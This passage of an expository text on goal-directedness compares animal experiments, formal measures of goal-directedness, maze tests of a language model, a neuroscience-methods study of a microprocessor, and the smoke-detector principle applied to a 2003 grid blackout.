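Nagel's tests of persistence and plasticity can identify an end state to which a system keeps returning, but not how the system gets there. Okasha gives the example of *Portia* spiders, which detour around obstacles to reach their prey. A spider appears to have planned its route, because it seems to scan the ground before it sets off and keeps going even when the detour takes the prey out of sight.

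Experiments suggest a simpler mechanism, in which the spider chooses its direction at each moment by a rule of thumb that depends on whether it sees horizontal lines. Following the rule usually leads it along the most direct route.

A researcher could distinguish a planner from a spider with this rule by altering the lines and leaving the usable routes as they were. A planner should still reach the prey, whereas a spider that relies on the lines should go wrong. Researchers took the same approach with mayflies when they varied polarisation separately from brightness and shine. Blocking a path would not distinguish the planner from the spider, because both might find another way.

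### Does the animal stop when the outcome loses its value?

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a stricter test. A rat may press a lever because it wants food and knows that pressing produces it, or it may press out of habit whenever it is in front of the lever. To tell the difference, an experimenter makes the food unattractive and checks whether the rat presses less. "Goal-directed" has a narrower meaning here than in Nagel's work, because the behaviour must depend on the animal's representation of an outcome it currently wants.

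In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) used this test on 27 mice. Pressing a lever earned each mouse a small amount of chocolate or vanilla nutrition drink. In the main stage of training, a reward became available after 30 seconds on average. One group trained on this schedule for two days and the other for seven.

Before the test, a mouse could drink as much as it liked of the flavour it had earned in training. It then had ten minutes with the lever but received no rewards, so it could not discover during the test that the drink had become less appealing. On another day the mouse filled up on the other flavour instead, which controlled for the effect of simply being full. The researchers calculated

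devaluation index = devalued presses / (devalued presses + valued presses)

where "devalued" refers to the day on which the mouse had filled up on its own flavour. A mouse that pressed 20 times that day and 60 times on the other would score 0.25, and a mouse that made no distinction would score 0.5. The briefly trained mice pressed much less for the devalued drink, while the group with longer training pressed about equally on both days.

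The researchers then reversed the arrangement. A drink arrived every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the timer. The mice with longer training pressed more and got fewer drinks. When the researchers inhibited the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, these mice became sensitive to the changes again.

An observer who watched only the training sessions could have described both groups as pressing to get a drink. Someone relying on that description would have correctly predicted what only one of the groups did next. The same behaviour can therefore begin as the pursuit of an outcome and become a response to a situation, even though it usually achieves the same result.

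Dickinson also requires that the animal be able to learn which action causes the reward. Okasha thinks this is too demanding, because an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without reasoning about causes. A habit can also have a function. Selection may have favoured brains that form habits because an animal that stops weighing familiar actions can attend to something else.

### Trials outside the selecting conditions

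To separate a proxy from the selection criterion, a researcher has to change the conditions, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in CoinRun. Trying several degrees of change also helps, since Herre's fig wasps did best with the numbers of mothers their species usually met.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, in grid mazes. The model received a text map and moved one square at a time towards a goal. It chose the best move less often when mazes were larger or had more walls. But rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model did not seem to depend on incidental features of the layout, such as the goal being on the right.

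The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always collected the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, it still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of trials, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, it took the key 67 per cent of the time.

The model's attraction to the key was fairly weak. It made few mistakes in the maze without a door, and a model unaffected by the key would have passed over it about half the time when the routes were equal. The instructions had also explained what keys do, which may have made this one seem relevant. Even so, the rotated mazes alone would have suggested that only the goal influenced the model's route. A system can be robust to one kind of change and sensitive to another, so generalising from a single successful trial is risky.

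### Measuring goal-directedness

Several researchers have tried to express such evidence as a number. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. If it is a "device", its next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it. If it is an "agent", it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional errors. They calculate how probable the observed path is on each assumption. If *D* is the probability for devices and *A* the probability for agents, and both were equally likely beforehand, then

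probability of an agent = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device. An indirect path of 66 steps, where 36 would have been enough, still favoured an agent because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions. A triangle that ran in circles or followed the walls was classified as a device.

The wall-following result depends on the list of possible goals. The researchers included only the four balloons, though one might also say that the triangle's goal was to stay near walls. They accept that the probability is subjective and varies with what the observer already knows. They discuss the thermostat as a borderline case because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions.

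MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, calculate how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. A system need not be perfect to count, so they consider every level of success it could have. For each level they construct the most random behaviour that achieves it. The version that best predicts the system's actual choices gives the score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG):

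MEG = average of [ln *q* − ln(1/*k*)], summed over the decisions

Here *q* is the probability that the best version gives to the choice the system made, and *k* is the number of options. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best version does the same, so the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because both behaviours are equally unlikely to be accidental. A mouse that moves at random scores zero. Reaching an easier goal gives a lower score because it is weaker evidence that the mouse was aiming for that goal.

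MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score depends on which variables the researcher chooses and on the test conditions. In a lake where brighter water is always more dangerous, plankton would get the same score for controlling how much light they get as for avoiding predators. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score if its "goal" is defined as performing the actions it performs.

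These measures can also confuse a lack of ability with a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate them by calculating

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a language model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks chosen from a set. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can take any number of inexact measurements. The researchers first test how well the model estimates the height of a single block, then simulate the towers it would build if it used that ability fully. With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm. If the simulated tower is 16.8 cm tall and the model actually builds one of 16.2 cm, it achieves 1.2 cm of a possible 1.8 cm gain over a random pair, for a score of about 0.67.

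Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 fell short of a full score on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Encouraging the models in the prompt helped only a little. Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method also relies on the assumption that a model that can do each subtask can combine them. A low score might therefore reflect difficulty keeping track of a longer task rather than reluctance to measure.

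Arghal and colleagues supplemented their behavioural tests by training small programs, called probes, to recover information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map that included the model's position and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This evidence helps distinguish a model that is heading for the wrong thing from one whose map puts the goal in the wrong place. But a probe shows only that information is present, so researchers also have to alter the information to find out whether the model uses it.

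In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such measure can be objective. They think such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system. If a maze contains no cheese, for example, a mouse looking for cheese may move just like one that is wandering. If there is cheese, the mouse might want that particular piece, any cheese, or not to be hungry. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other expects, and the calculations can quickly become unmanageable.

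An experimenter can settle some of these questions by swapping the cheese for bread or feeding the mouse beforehand. If two descriptions of a goal predict the same behaviour in every condition that matters, someone interested only in prediction need not choose between them. Experiments can rule out candidate goals but can't prove that the remaining one is correct, because the list of possible goals is endless. It is safest to report a score with the goals compared and the conditions used.

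### A microprocessor under the neuroscientist's methods

Looking inside a system is useful only if the method can recover how the system works. Researchers cannot easily check this on a brain, because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely.

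The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed its circuits and reconstructed the connections among its 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches. Jonas and Kording used a simulation accurate enough to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated the three games as the chip's behaviours.

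A program analyzed a chip's wiring and sorted the transistors into types by their connections. Some of the groups made sense, such as one containing transistors that store information. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not show how the chip computes.

Jonas and Kording then disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the other 385 stopped some games but not others. These 385 transistors belong to simple circuits, such as ones that add numbers, which many programs can use, so a researcher who concluded that the chip has "*Donkey Kong* transistors" would be wrong.

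They also recorded the activity of single transistors and of larger regions, and looked for statistical relationships among them. Many of the results resembled those from brains. None of the methods revealed the repeating cycle that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the circuits that carry it out and stores the result.

Someone who had only the lesion results could easily mistake this orderly machine for a tangle, because about 45 per cent of its parts would seem unnecessary and nearly as many would seem necessary for everything. A system may therefore look tangled because of the method used to study it. The same caution applies to the 149 genes of unknown function in the minimal cell, which may have separate jobs that nobody has identified.

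Jonas and Kording show that a method's failure on an organism counts as evidence of disorder only if the method has already succeeded on a system of known design. Their study does not show that brains or cells have a tidy plan that a better method would reveal. Thompson's evolved circuit did depend on interactions that an engineer would have excluded.

Their choice of behaviours also made the task harder, as they acknowledge, because starting a game uses many of the chip's abilities at once. They suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Someone who knew that the chip's purpose was to carry out instructions would have thought of testing one instruction at a time. A correct idea of purpose can therefore help researchers find the parts even when it does not reveal them directly.

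### Malfunction and mismatch

A part malfunctions when it no longer does its job in the conditions it was selected or designed for. A mismatch occurs when the part works as before but the conditions have changed. Both can cause the same harm, so they are easy to confuse, but a researcher could tell them apart by restoring the old conditions. If a mayfly that laid its eggs on asphalt chooses water when there is no road nearby, then laying on asphalt was the result of a mismatch rather than a malfunction.

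Even in the old conditions, a response that usually achieves nothing may be working well. Nesse calls this the smoke-detector principle, because people accept an alarm that goes off when they burn toast so that it will also go off in a real fire. Let *F* be the cost of responding, which is what an animal loses in a false alarm, and let *H* be the harm from a threat that it ignores. Suppose that responding always prevents the harm. If the chance of a real threat is *p*, responding costs *F* and ignoring it costs *pH* on average. The animal should respond whenever

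*p* > *F*/*H*

If being caught is 100 times as harmful as running away, an animal should run whenever the chance of a predator exceeds one in 100. When the chance is just above that, almost 99 of every 100 alarms will be false.

Suppose that in one season an animal hears 10 loud crashes, each with a 50 per cent chance of coming from a predator; 1,000 rustles, each with a 2 per cent chance; and 10,000 faint sounds, each with a 0.1 per cent chance. On average, 35 of these noises come from predators. The table gives the total harm to the animal under three strategies, counting each flight as 1 and each missed predator as 100.

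| Flees from | Flights | Predators missed | Total cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes only | 10 | 30 | 3,010 | 50% |
| Crashes and rustles | 1,010 | 10 | 2,010 | 97.5% |
| Every noise | 11,010 | 0 | 11,010 | 99.7% |

The best strategy produces 985 false alarms. An observer might well call an animal that uses it defective and prefer one that flees only from crashes. That second animal is right far more often, but its total losses are 50% higher.

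Nesse applies the principle to pain, vomiting and anxiety. It helps explain why doctors can often suppress these defences safely, since many individual responses are unnecessary, although suppressing one that the patient needs can be dangerous. An alarm can still be too sensitive under this principle. The animal that flees from every noise avoids every predator but does far worse than the others. Judging whether an alarm is too sensitive requires estimating *p*, *F* and *H* independently of how the animal behaves.

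Now suppose that most of the predators disappear, and a rustle has only a 0.1 per cent chance of coming from one. Running from rustles becomes wasteful, and an animal that still does it has a mismatch with its environment. An animal that runs because an ear infection makes faint sounds seem like rustles has a malfunction. Both animals run from harmless noises, so a biologist would have to examine their hearing or test them where predators are common to tell them apart. Nobody can recreate the ancestral conditions for human anxiety, and estimates of what *F* and *H* used to be are uncertain.

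A specification makes malfunction easier to identify in a machine, but a machine can depart from its specification and still do its job, as Cook observed, or follow its specification and fail. Ariane 5's measuring units did the latter when they shut down in response to an error, as their programmers had specified.

### What a known purpose lets one infer

Knowing a system's purpose is always useful, but the conclusions it supports depend on how the system came about. In the table, "mixed" refers to systems that people partly planned and partly kept because they worked, such as Linux.

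| | Designed system | Selected system | Mixed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parts** | Most have a job that somebody chose and may have recorded | Many helped ancestors reproduce, but one part may do several jobs or benefit only itself | Some have recorded jobs, while others remain because nobody risked removing them |
| **Repair** | Return the part to its specification | Compare with healthy individuals, and check whether the symptom is a defence | Fix the part, then check what has come to depend on it |
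| **Safe range** | The stated limits, if somebody tested them | Roughly the conditions that ancestors often met | The conditions in which the present combination of parts has worked |
| **New conditions** | Reliable as far as the designers' predictions were right | May keep following a cue after the benefit has gone | Each part may follow its own rule and produce a result that nobody predicted |

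The North American electricity grid is also a mixed system. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Three major lines in Ohio had failed after touching trees, which shifted their power to other lines. A protective relay then disconnected another important line, between Sammis and Star, and most of the remaining failures followed within about seven minutes.

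The relay's job was to disconnect the line during a short circuit. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the relay responded to the ratio of voltage to current. That afternoon, low voltage and a very heavy load also reduced the ratio, although there was no short circuit. The ratio was a proxy for a short circuit, and it became unreliable when the grid was under unusual strain.

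Engineers make such relays sensitive for the reason Nesse gives for alarms in animals. An undetected short circuit can destroy equipment, while a needless disconnection normally does little harm (*F* is small) because neighbouring lines can carry the extra power. On that afternoon the neighbouring lines had little room left, so a single false alarm was extremely harmful. A setting that suits one line in ordinary conditions can endanger the whole grid when many lines are close to their limits.

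The relay was not broken, so replacing it with an identical one would not have helped. Instead, the organisation that sets reliability standards for North American grids required companies to adjust such relays to tolerate heavier loads. Knowing that the grid's purpose was to supply electricity helped people decide what to fix. But an engineer would have needed to know the relay's setting and the line's voltage and current to predict that the line would disconnect.
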